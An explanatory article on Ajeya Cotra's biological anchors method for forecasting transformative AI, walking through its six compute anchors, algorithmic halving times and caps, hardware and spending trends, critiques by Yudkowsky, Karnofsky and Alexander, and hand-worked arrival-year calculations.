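# How algorithmic progress assumptions separate conservative from aggressive biological anchors forecasts

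## How the model turns a compute estimate into an arrival year

The biological anchors model is a quantitative method for forecasting when transformative AI (TAI) could arrive. TAI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra developed the method at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from advanced AI, and described it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She circulated the report as a four-part draft, with a template spreadsheet where readers can enter their own values. In the post that released it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

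In an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra traced the approach to forecasts from the 1990s that she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Those forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain, extrapolated the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks they overlooked that a computer powerful enough to run a brain still needs the right program, and that finding this program through training takes far more computation than running it. Her report is mostly an attempt to estimate how much computation that search requires.

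### The question, and why compute stands in for the answer

Cotra asks in what year an AI project could first afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about TAI if many copies of it ran throughout the economy. She told Filan she had in mind an economy that doubles every two and a half years, compared with about every 25 years now.

The forecast compares two quantities for each year, both measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic). The training requirement is the FLOP needed to train the AI model with that year's algorithms. Physical compute is the FLOP that the best-funded project can buy that year. The arrival year is the first year in which physical compute meets the training requirement. Because these quantities are so large, researchers write them in the form 1e31, meaning 10 to the power 31,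 and compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explained in a 2022 summary of the report why the report focuses on computation when AI also needs data and ideas. Many of the methods behind modern AI had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Researchers had also found that performance improves predictably as training runs grow. Computation is also easy to count, unlike ideas. Epoch AI added that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012. The second figure comes from computer vision alone, so it is weak evidence of how much algorithmic progress could reduce the compute needed to train other kinds of system.

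Cotra uses the date when the computation becomes affordable as a proxy for when TAI arrives, and notes that the proxy could be wrong in either direction. TAI could come sooner if several specialised models, combined with ordinary programming, did the job before any single model could. It could come later if the right data or training environments weren't available by that date.

### From the brain to a training requirement

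All six of Cotra's anchors, the hypotheses about how much computation training TAI would take, use the human brain's computing speed. Her central figure is 1e15 FLOP per second, from a separate investigation by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The reasoning is that the brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. Sceptics reply that the brain is poorly understood and that neurons may do much more computation than this. Carlsmith looked into many such possibilities and found most of them not very plausible. Cotra accepts his judgement and calls the brain figure the most important input in the model.

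Cotra reasons that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts, but that a transformative model could do without some of a brain's abilities, which saves about one order of magnitude. She therefore settles on 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A person reads three or four words in that second.

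For four of the anchors she then computes the 2020 training requirement as a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The term in brackets is the number of data points needed to set the parameters, with K and α based on experience with existing networks. Cotra's central value for α is about 0.8, so a model with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points. H is the effective horizon length, which causes most of the spread among the three neural network anchors.

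### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how long a model must act, in subjective seconds, before anyone can tell how well it did. That stretch of activity counts as one data point. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. A model playing a ten-minute game of StarCraft gets it only at the end, and one working through a hard textbook problem might not get it for an hour. Cotra's extreme case is an animal whose single data point is whether it reproduced. Since the model has to run for the whole stretch to produce each data point, a thousandfold longer horizon requires a thousand times more training compute, all else equal.

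Cotra applies the formula to a hypothetical model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one subjective hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at her optimistic 2020 price. She finds it unsurprising that nobody had paid this for a skill of so little commercial value.

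Cotra calls the horizon length for TAI "currently my biggest source of uncertainty" within the neural network hypotheses. Existing training methods need vastly more examples than people do to learn new skills, so she expects that a transformative model would have to acquire a more efficient way of learning during training. That could require a long horizon. Evolution shaped this ability in animals over generations lasting months or years, and telling which of two similar models learns better might take a comparable stretch of experience. A shorter horizon might be enough if human overseers reward behaviour that is likely to pay off later, just as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can also break long tasks into short steps of reasoning, and some skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

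How short and long tasks combine is also unsettled. In one simple scheme, Cotra assigns a share q of the training data to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks about 32 years long. Nothing known in 2020 could determine q, yet the overall horizon is 15 subjective minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 subjective years if q is 0.2.

### The six anchors

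The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raises this by three orders of magnitude, largely because machine learning systems need much more experience than people do. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

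The three neural network anchors all assume a model of about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and differ only in horizon length. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds. Several researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might take up most of the training compute, in which case a horizon this short would be enough.

The medium-horizon anchor ranges from about 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks of subjective time, with a median of 8.8 hours. Cotra considers it the most likely of the six because human feedback and similar techniques could plausibly shorten a horizon of many months by 2 or 3 orders of magnitude.

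The long-horizon anchor extends to about 32 subjective years, with a median of one year. Cotra calls it a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side, because it allows for no shortcuts. (The report prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of this range, apparently a slip: a one-year median requires a lower end of a million seconds, which is the figure Epoch AI gives.)

The genome anchor still assumes that running the model takes about as much compute as the brain uses, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but it shrinks the model to 7.5e8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact model. She finds the anchor more convincing as a guess at how much long-horizon learning an ordinary network would have to do.

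The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that about 1e21 animals were alive at any moment over about 1e16 seconds, each computing at 1e4 FLOP per second, the rate of a nematode worm. Evolution involved far larger populations than an efficient search would need, so she thinks the total could well be too high.

Each anchor is a probability distribution spanning several orders of magnitude. The table lists each anchor's median and the weight Cotra gives it, which she interprets as the probability that the anchor describes the least computation that would have sufficed in 2020.

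| Anchor | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Epoch AI's figures, where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 | 20% | 1e32; 15% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 1e33 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 | 30% | |
| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 | 15% | 1e37; 20% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | |
| Requirement above all six | none | 10% | |

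The discrepancies in the last column matter to anyone who rebuilds the model from summaries. Cotra derives these values in Part 3 of the report, which supports the figures in the middle columns, and her totals confirm the weights. She puts 35% on the three anchors that require the least compute, which works only if the short-horizon anchor has 20%. She puts 80% on all the anchors that require less compute than evolution, which leaves 15% for the long-horizon anchor. A year later she gave Filan the same range for the neural network anchors, 1e31 to 1e38. Epoch AI may have worked from a different version of the draft.

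The lifetime median also reflects a correction to the distribution, which originally centred on 1e27 FLOP and gave significant probability to amounts that companies could already afford. The largest published training run at the time, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 1e23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. Cotra argues that if so little computation could produce TAI, some company would probably have done it, or at least have earned enormous sums on the way. She therefore rules out everything below 1e23 FLOP and discounts values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller discounts for higher values. The correction removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changes the other anchors.

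The final row covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra puts this at 10%, could accept 25%, and does not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her main argument for a low probability is that machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation it took to evolve them. By her figures, the whole AlphaStar run used less computation than one second of evolution. She cannot estimate how much computation TAI would take in this case, so she assumes that nobody would develop it this century, which she calls somewhat conservative.

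### From six distributions to one curve

Nearly all of these requirements exceeded what 2020 budgets could buy. Three trends close the gap. Algorithmic progress lowers the training requirement, at a rate and up to a limit that Cotra sets for each anchor. Hardware prices fall, so each dollar buys more FLOP, and willingness to spend on a single training run grows.

For any year Y, the model then combines the anchors in a weighted sum:

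P(Y) = w₁ × p₁(Y) + w₂ × p₂(Y) + … + w₆ × p₆(Y)

Here w is an anchor's weight and p(Y) is the share of that anchor's distribution at or below the physical compute of year Y, after algorithmic progress up to that year has shifted the distribution downwards. Physical compute is a single projected number for each year, so nearly all the spread in the result comes from uncertainty about the requirement, which spans about 22 OOM, as Cotra told Filan. Repeating the sum for every year from 2025 to 2100 gives a rising curve for the probability that some project can afford to train a transformative model by each year.

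The median is the year in which this curve crosses 50%. It marks even odds that TAI is affordable, not the year in which TAI will most likely appear or a date by which anyone will have deployed it. The median also depends on the 10% set aside for requirements above every anchor. That share never becomes affordable this century, so the curve reaches 50% only when about 56% (50/90) of the probability on the six anchors is affordable. The medium-horizon anchor appears to matter most for the date, because the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together carry 35% of the weight, and adding it brings the total to 65%. If each anchor were a single number, the median would be the year in which a project could afford the medium-horizon requirement. The distributions are wide and overlap, so this only roughly locates the actual median.

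With Cotra's best-guess settings, the model gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary. The summary's table gives about 47% for 2050, while *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a later comparison of Cotra's inputs with other forecasters' answers, gives about 46%. With the weights held at their 2020 values, the curve could not pass 90% this century, so by subtraction roughly 12 percentage points are on anchor values that would still be too expensive in 2100.

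The weights are the most subjective part of the exercise, so Cotra tried others. The median changed little when she weighted all six anchors equally, or when she kept only the three neural network anchors and weighted those equally. But equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the first five and ten years, because they emphasize the anchors that require the least compute more. She told Filan that she trusted the median more than the model's other outputs.

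Cotra gave 2050 as her own median for transformative AI (TAI), a round number that avoids suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for dates well before 2050, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay even a well-funded project. She thought they were too low for late dates, because by then researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up 2020 methods.

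## The halving time and the cap

Cotra's model uses two numbers for each anchor to describe algorithmic progress, such as network designs that learn the same skill with less computation. The halving time, h, is the number of years better methods take to halve the computation required. The cap, C, is the most these methods can ever reduce that requirement from its 2020 value, in orders of magnitude (OOM).

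A halving time of h years means that efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(1/h) each year. Efficiency therefore grows 41% a year with a two-year halving time and 22% a year with a 3.5-year halving time. After 20 years, the compute requirement has fallen about 1,000-fold, or 3 OOM, in the first case and only about 50-fold in the second.

The table shows Cotra's best-guess values. The halving times, caps and medians for 2100 come from later readers' quotations of the list in her report. The yearly gains and the dates in the last column are calculated from these figures.

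| Anchor | Halving time (years) | Gain per year | Cap (OOM) | Median requirement, 2020 → 2100 (FLOP) | Year the cap runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 22% | 2 | 1e28 → 1e26 | 2043 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 | 26% | 2 | 1e31 → 3e29 | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 | 26% | 3 | 3e33 → 3e30 | 2050 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 | 41% | 3 | 3e34 → 3e31 | 2040 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 | 41% | 4 | 1e38 → 1e34 | 2047 |
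| Evolution | 2 | 41% | 5 | 1e41 → 1e36 | 2053 |

The 3e29 entry is slightly off, because two orders of magnitude below 1e31 is 1e29. A short-horizon median closer to 3e31 would explain the difference, and that figure also lies between Cotra's 1e31 and Epoch AI's 1e32.

Summaries of the report usually condense the table. Both Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* and Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten review, *Biological Anchors*, give a single halving time range of two to three years, omitting the slower lifetime value. Alexander's worked example also reduces the requirement tenfold per decade without mentioning a limit. A reader who rebuilds the model from that description would let algorithmic progress continue for too long.

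### When the caps run out

If better methods halve the requirement every h years from 2020, then by year Y they have cut it by a factor of 2^((Y − 2020)/h). Progress reaches the cap when this factor equals 10^C. Ten is about 2^3.32, so each OOM takes 3.32 halvings, or 3.32 × h years:

Year the cap runs out = 2020 + 3.32 × h × C

The medium-horizon anchor reaches its cap of 3 OOM in 2040, after about ten halvings of two years each. The long-horizon anchor improves at the same rate, but its cap is one OOM higher, so it continues for almost seven more years. The short-horizon anchor also stops improving in 2040, because its cap is lower but it improves more slowly.

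By this calculation, the requirements for the short- and medium-horizon anchors, which carry half of Cotra's total weight, stop falling around 2040. By 2050, close to the model's median, only the evolution anchor's requirement can still fall. After that, the other five can become more affordable only through cheaper hardware or larger budgets.

The formula assumes steady progress and then a sudden stop, but Cotra confirmed to Filan that algorithmic progress in the model follows a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off near a maximum. She recalled that all her caps "tap out in like 2060 plus", later than any date in the table.

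The two accounts may be compatible. The simplest logistic curve with the same starting rate and the same maximum is:

Efficiency gain since 2020 = M / (1 + (M − 1) × 2^(−(Y − 2020)/h)), where M = 10^C

In the year the sudden-stop formula reaches the cap, this curve has reached half the maximum gain, for example 500-fold instead of 1,000-fold. It comes within 1% of the maximum 13 to 23 years later, between 2053 and 2070 depending on the anchor, which roughly matches Cotra's recollection. The smoothing changes the forecast little because this curve never falls behind the sudden-stop version by more than a factor of two, or one halving. A curve that began to bend much earlier would fall further behind.

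Cotra also told Filan that the results are more sensitive to the rate of progress than to the cap. Because she placed the caps after her median, she reasoned that loosening them would mostly raise the probabilities after 2060. Tightening them would flatten the curve sooner and push the median later.

Her listed values suggest that the caps start to matter sooner than that. Without a cap, halving every two years for 30 years would cut the medium-horizon requirement by 4.5 OOM by 2050, but the cap limits the reduction to 3 OOM. The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight, so loosening its cap would probably make the median forecast earlier.

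### Where the halving times came from

The main source is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI study by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six leading open-source image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and counted the FLOP needed to train each one to the accuracy that the influential classifier AlexNet achieved in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet B0, the 2019 model, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. On a steady trend through the six points, the requirement halves about every 16 months.

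Hernandez and Brown found a similar pace in the much older field of linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Between 1996 and 2017, the time that the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of these problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. This suggests that a steady trend can last for two decades, although it is only weak evidence about whether neural networks will follow one.

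Cotra's other source was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers areas such as game playing and factoring large numbers. Cotra chose not to examine it in detail because Grace wrote most of it before the deep learning boom and her results are hard to convert into the computation needed for a fixed task. Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who knew the results and judged them consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

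Cotra then lengthened these halving times for two reasons. First, image classification and the tasks in Grace's study are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so the computation needed to train one could fall only indirectly, for instance if a better design for image classifiers also helped. Second, a transformative model might depend on several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and movement, and halving the computation needed to train it could then take progress on each of them.

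Cotra gave no formula for the adjustment. Her halving times of 24 to 42 months are 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as the ImageNet figure, and the longest, for the lifetime anchor, is longer than any in Christiano's range. Her adjustment lowers the yearly efficiency gain from 68% to between 22% and 41%. Over 20 years without a cap, the ImageNet rate would reduce the compute requirement by 4.5 OOM, while her rates would reduce it by 1.7 to 3 OOM. These comparisons are calculated from the halving times. Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected some readers to prefer faster rates than the evidence showed, not slower ones.

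The ImageNet result can also support a faster rate. Hernandez and Brown measured how little compute newer methods needed to reproduce a 2012 result, which was no longer difficult by 2019. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites research published after Cotra's report to argue that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious savings, and faster on hard ones. If he is right, the benchmark understated the pace at the frontier of AI, and Cotra's adjustment made the estimate worse.

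Cotra's section on these numbers, which Alexander reprints, begins with a note that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on the model's other three main components. She told Filan in 2021 that her estimate of algorithmic progress was probably her worst apart from the anchors themselves, worse than those for hardware prices and spending, and that it varied the most from one type of algorithm to another.

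The blogger Nostalgebraist, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, praised her candour but objected that she had "spent time on the wrong things", because a few weakly supported numbers could determine the outcome of an apparently elaborate model.

The model also understates how uncertain these numbers are, because Cotra entered algorithmic progress, like hardware prices and spending, as a single forecast for each year. Someone who thinks the halving time could be anywhere from one year to four can't enter that range and has to rerun the spreadsheet with different values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model as overconfident for this reason.

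A fixed halving time also assumes that progress continues at the same rate regardless of research spending. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, builds on Cotra's model but drops this assumption. In his model, the pace of algorithmic and hardware progress depends on research spending, which he expects to grow. The halving time is therefore an output of the model and can shorten as spending rises.

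### Why larger anchors get larger caps

Cotra reasoned that if an anchor implies TAI needs little compute, its methods must already be close to the best possible, so she gave it less room to improve. The evolution anchor has more room because a deliberate search could surely avoid much of the work that evolution did, whereas the lifetime anchor starts from a learner that is already efficient. Even after all possible progress, the lifetime anchor's median of 1e26 FLOP is still 100 times what a brain performs while growing up.

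The same reasoning appears to explain why anchors that require more compute have shorter halving times. Together, the halving time and the cap narrow the span of the anchors' medians from 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 to 10 in 2100, without changing the anchors' order.

The reasoning supports larger caps for larger anchors, but it doesn't determine how large the caps should be. Cotra told Filan that she "basically made up" the points at which progress stops, with "basically nothing to go on". For hardware, she could work from a record of prices improving by about 12 OOM over 75 years, and she guessed that the next 80 years would bring about half as much improvement. No comparable record existed for the methods used to train neural networks.

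In other areas of computing, the limit can sometimes be found. Cotra described a researcher funded by Open Philanthropy who was tracing the history of important algorithms and comparing the best known method for each with the best that is mathematically possible. For example, sorting N items by comparing them provably takes a number of steps proportional to at least N log N, and existing methods achieve this. Further gains can come only from approximations or from making each step faster. No similar limit is known for training a transformative model, so the size of the caps remains a matter of judgement.

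Another question is when the model should start counting algorithmic progress. Filan suspected that the quality of current algorithms had little influence on Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement, and asked whether someone building the model in 2050 would account for the progress made by then. Cotra acknowledged that the argument is "kind of timeless", since its basic case from the brain could have been made at any time since about 1950. She said someone using it in 1960 might have arrived at the same requirement and then assumed one to three orders of magnitude of progress by 2020.

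Cotra compared nature with the human designs of the day so that the starting point would reflect 2020 technology. She also made the range of possible model sizes wide enough that ten years of progress in either direction would hardly change the overall picture. At her rates of algorithmic progress, ten years is worth 0.9 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

### Breakthroughs outside the curve

The halving time and the cap describe only steady algorithmic improvement, which Cotra distinguished from breakthroughs that would take TAI from practically impossible to broadly feasible. She accounted for breakthroughs through the 10% probability that TAI needs more computation than any anchor suggests. She told Filan that this probability falls to 3% by 2100, and that the model spreads the difference across the six anchors in proportion to their weights.

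This slightly changes the curve. If the share falls in a straight line, it is about 7% in 2052, and the curve reaches 50% when about 54% of the anchors' probability is on affordable values, instead of the 56% that fixed weights would imply. The 78% probability for 2100 also leaves about 19 percentage points, rather than 12, on anchor values that are still too expensive. These figures are calculated.

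During the interview, Cotra tested how much each part contributed. When she held the share at 10%, the probability of affordable TAI by 2100 fell from about 80% to 70%, and the probabilities for earlier dates hardly moved. When she removed steady algorithmic progress, the 2100 probability fell to 60%, and the 2036 probability fell from about 20% to 12%. In her model, steady progress matters more than breakthroughs, especially for the early dates that Open Philanthropy cared about most.

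She left out another kind of breakthrough, one that changes the weights on the anchors. For example, researchers might have a 5% chance of making the lifetime anchor work in 2020 and a 50% chance by 2080. Modelling this would have meant inventing a schedule for the weights, and she doubted such breakthroughs were important.

### Can a smooth curve represent a change of method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the report's approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). According to Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, he objected partly that a fundamental change of method would make the calculations irrelevant, and that no adjustment for algorithmic progress could account for such a change. The comparison is with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could build in 1920.

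In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict the first spaceship. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, takes its size as his anchor, and works out when ships will be that large. Ships were getting bigger, but he could not have used that trend to predict when someone would invent the rocket.

The objection applies to the halving time. Calling 2040 methods 1,000 times as efficient as 2020 methods means that the 2020 methods could produce the same system with 1,000 times the computation. If more computation stops improving the older methods' results before that point, no amount of it will produce the same system, and the multiplier has no clear meaning.

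One defence of the model is that changes of method tend to average out. When an old technique stops benefiting from more computation, researchers replace it with one that still does, and the long-run trend stays fairly smooth. The ImageNet trend partly supports this, since it includes several changes in network design. But those networks all belonged to the same broad family, so the trend can't show what a more fundamental change would look like.

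In an excerpt on *Bio Anchors*, a page in an index of Alexander's blog, Yudkowsky places the right anchor for training somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of experience. He expects new paradigms to move AI from the first towards the second, so he thinks Cotra's method is more likely to put TAI too late than too early.

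In terms of Cotra's model, this would be a move from one anchor to another, which is much larger than any cap allows. The evolution and lifetime medians are 13 OOM apart, and the evolution anchor's cap is 5 OOM. The medium-horizon and lifetime medians are about 6.5 OOM apart, and the medium-horizon cap is 3 OOM. The closest equivalent in her framework is the change in weights that she decided not to model.

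Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, accepts much of this criticism in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he was answering sceptics in general, not Yudkowsky. He agrees that the report "acts as if" developers will build TAI through brute-force training and as if computation is the only major obstacle. He also agrees that a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could bring TAI much sooner for reasons the model leaves out.

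He defends the report as useful for setting bounds on the date. He argues that by 2060 developers will be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and will have had 40 years to improve their algorithms and remove other obstacles. He would therefore be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then, and he puts the probability at 50%. He thinks a new paradigm before 2036 is possible but sees no particular reason to expect one.

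A late bound still holds if a breakthrough brings TAI early, but it is less reliable if TAI can't happen without a breakthrough. Cotra discussed the second case with Filan. Her model assumes that, with some amount of computation in the biological range, researchers could use what they already know to work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. Someone who gives that assumption a 10% chance should get at most a 10% chance of TAI this century from the model. Cotra accepts that breakthroughs could make her forecast too late, but she doesn't think TAI depends on them.

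Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective, which draws on another few years of evidence, finds that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not occurred by 2026. AI had improved mainly through more computation and through algorithmic gains that researchers could express as a multiplier on it. Alexander considers one possible exception, the rise around 2024 of models that use extra computation while answering a question. He decides it was too small to count as a new paradigm, though others might reasonably disagree.

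Alexander also gives Yudkowsky credit for a related argument, that TAI would probably arrive before 2050 either way, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would find better ones first. Alexander thinks this conclusion was basically right, but that existing methods, rather than new ones, are bringing the date forward. In his view, the smooth curve was a reasonable way to describe algorithmic progress, and Cotra's main error was setting the halving time too long.

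## How software, hardware and spending together set the date

The halving time and the cap determine how far an anchor's training requirement falls. The date when a project can afford the remaining compute also depends on trends in the price of hardware and the budget for a single training run. Cotra's model describes both trends with a few numbers, so a reader can estimate the arrival year for one anchor by hand.

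### What the largest project can afford

The forecast starts in 2025 because, as Epoch AI explains, Cotra expected training runs to grow very quickly from 2020 to 2025 and more slowly afterwards. In her model, a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP in 2025, assuming chips run at about a third of peak speed. The most expensive training run that year costs $1 billion in 2020 dollars, so it uses 4e26 FLOP of physical compute, about 160 times what Google used to train PaLM, a large language model from 2022.

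The price of computation halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 1e24 FLOP. Epoch AI's summary describes this limit as a fall of six orders of magnitude, which would take about 50 years, so hardware would stop getting cheaper in about 2075. The exact increase, from 4e17 to 1e24 FLOP per dollar, is 6.4 orders of magnitude and takes 53 years, which moves the date to about 2078.

The budget for the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches the spending ceiling, 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, and she assumes that GDP grows 3% a year. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the ceiling is about $240 billion in 2025. These inputs imply that the largest run reaches the ceiling in 2042, at a cost of about $400 billion. After that, budgets can grow only as fast as GDP. They pass $1 trillion around 2073,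 which fits Karnofsky's description of a model in which AI companies eventually spend "$1 trillion and beyond" on training.

These budgets are for one training run, so they can't be compared with a company's total spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total also covers research and serving customers.

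Cotra put much less work into the hardware and spending trends than into the 2020 requirement, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

### The crossing as a meeting of straight lines

Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. One doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude (OOM), so a price that halves every 2.5 years adds 0.120 OOM a year to physical compute. Spending that doubles every two years adds another 0.151 OOM a year, while spending that grows with GDP at 3% adds only 0.013. Physical compute therefore rises in three straight stretches, each flatter than the last.

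| Start of stretch (Y₀) | Log10 of physical compute at the start (b) | OOM gained per year (g) | Yearly growth | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 26.6 | 0.271 | 87% | Cheaper hardware, budgets doubling every two years |
| 2042.3 | 31.3 | 0.133 | 36% | Cheaper hardware, budgets growing with GDP |
| 2078.1 | 36.1 | 0.013 | 3% | Budgets growing with GDP |

Let r be the log10 of an anchor's 2020 training requirement. Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement by s = 0.301/h orders of magnitude a year, where h is the halving time in years, until the total reduction reaches the cap, C. After that, the requirement stays constant.

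Two dates follow from this. One is the year in which physical compute would meet the requirement if algorithmic progress never ran out:

Rate date = Y₀ + (r − s × (Y₀ − 2020) − b) / (g + s)

The other is the year in which physical compute would meet the requirement if algorithmic progress had already delivered everything the cap allows:

Cap date = Y₀ + (r − C − b) / g

Both formulas divide the gap at the start of the stretch by the speed at which the gap closes. If the answer falls after the end of the stretch, the calculation moves to the next row of the table.

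The arrival year is the later of two dates, the date when algorithms have improved enough and the date when a project can afford the lowest requirement that the cap permits. Reaching the earlier date sooner does not change the arrival year.

The same comparison works with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since 2020. Algorithmic progress then raises the compute line instead of lowering the requirement, which stays at its 2020 value, and the lines cross in the same year. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* has a similar structure, with investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress as adjustable inputs. It derives its training requirement from scaling laws, the relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, while Cotra derives hers from the brain.

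### The medium-horizon anchor worked by hand

The medium-horizon neural network anchor has a median requirement of 3e34 FLOP, so r is 34.48. At the model's 2025 price, that much computation would cost about $75 quadrillion. Karnofsky's comparable rough estimate for training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks in 2021 is a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth.

The gap between 4e26 and 3e34 FLOP is 7.9 orders of magnitude (OOM). Without algorithmic progress, hardware and spending have to close all of it. By 2042, when budgets reach the ceiling, physical compute is 2e31 FLOP, which is 3.2 OOM short. Closing the rest at 0.133 OOM a year takes another 24 years, so compute reaches 3e34 FLOP in about 2066.

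Cotra's best-guess settings for this anchor are a halving time of two years and a cap of 3 OOM. With them, s is 0.151 and the rate date is:

2025 + (34.48 − 0.151 × 5 − 26.6) / (0.271 + 0.151) = 2041.9

The cap lowers the requirement to 3e31 FLOP, or 31.48 on the log scale. The first row of the table gives a cap date of 2043, which is already past the end of that stretch, so the second row applies:

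2042.3 + (31.48 − 31.3) / 0.133 = 2043.7

The cap date is later, so the median requirement becomes affordable in about 2044, with a training run costing about $420 billion. Algorithmic progress supplies 3.0 of the 7.9 orders of magnitude between 2025 physical compute and the 2020 requirement, larger budgets supply 2.6, and cheaper hardware supplies 2.3. Algorithmic progress brings the date forward by 22 years, from 2066 to 2044.

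Two simplifications affect this result slightly. The first is that the straight lines have sharp corners, whereas Cotra's algorithmic progress levels off gradually. Her spending probably does too, since she specifies its doubling time only for the start of the period. Using logistic curves for both moves the crossing to about 2045. The second is the starting year. Cotra describes the caps as improvement from 2020 levels, but the model applies its halving times from 2025 and has a separate entry for any earlier change. Leaving that entry at zero moves the crossing back by about half a year.

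### When faster progress stops helping

The table gives the crossing year for the medium-horizon median under different halving times and caps. Hernandez and Brown measured a halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. A halving time of 0.63 years means that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. All the dates are calculated from Cotra's hardware and spending inputs.

| Cap (OOM) | 3 years | 2 years | 16 months | 0.63 years |
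|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2066 | 2066 | 2066 | 2066 |
| 1 | 2059 | 2059 | 2059 | 2059 |
| 2 | 2051 | 2051 | 2051 | 2051 |
| 3 | 2046 | 2044 | 2044 | 2044 |
| 4 | 2046 | 2042 | 2039 | 2039 |
| 5 | 2046 | 2042 | 2039 | 2036 |
| None | 2046 | 2042 | 2039 | 2032 |

With Cotra's cap of 3 OOM, shortening the halving time from three years to two brings the date forward by two to three years. Shortening it further to 0.63 years has no effect. The faster rate reaches the cap in 2026 and the slower one in 2040, but in both cases a project can't afford the remaining 3e31 FLOP until 2044. Without the cap, shortening the halving time from two years to 0.63 would move the crossing from 2042 to 2032.

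The halving time stops mattering once algorithmic progress can use up the cap before the cap date. The longest halving time that achieves this is:

h = (cap date − 2020) / (3.32 × C)

For the medium-horizon anchor, this threshold is about 2.4 years. Cotra's two-year halving time is below it, so evidence of faster progress would not change the anchor's date unless it also justified a higher cap. Evidence of slower progress would still delay the date. With the 3.5-year halving time that Cotra uses for the lifetime anchor, the crossing would come in 2048.

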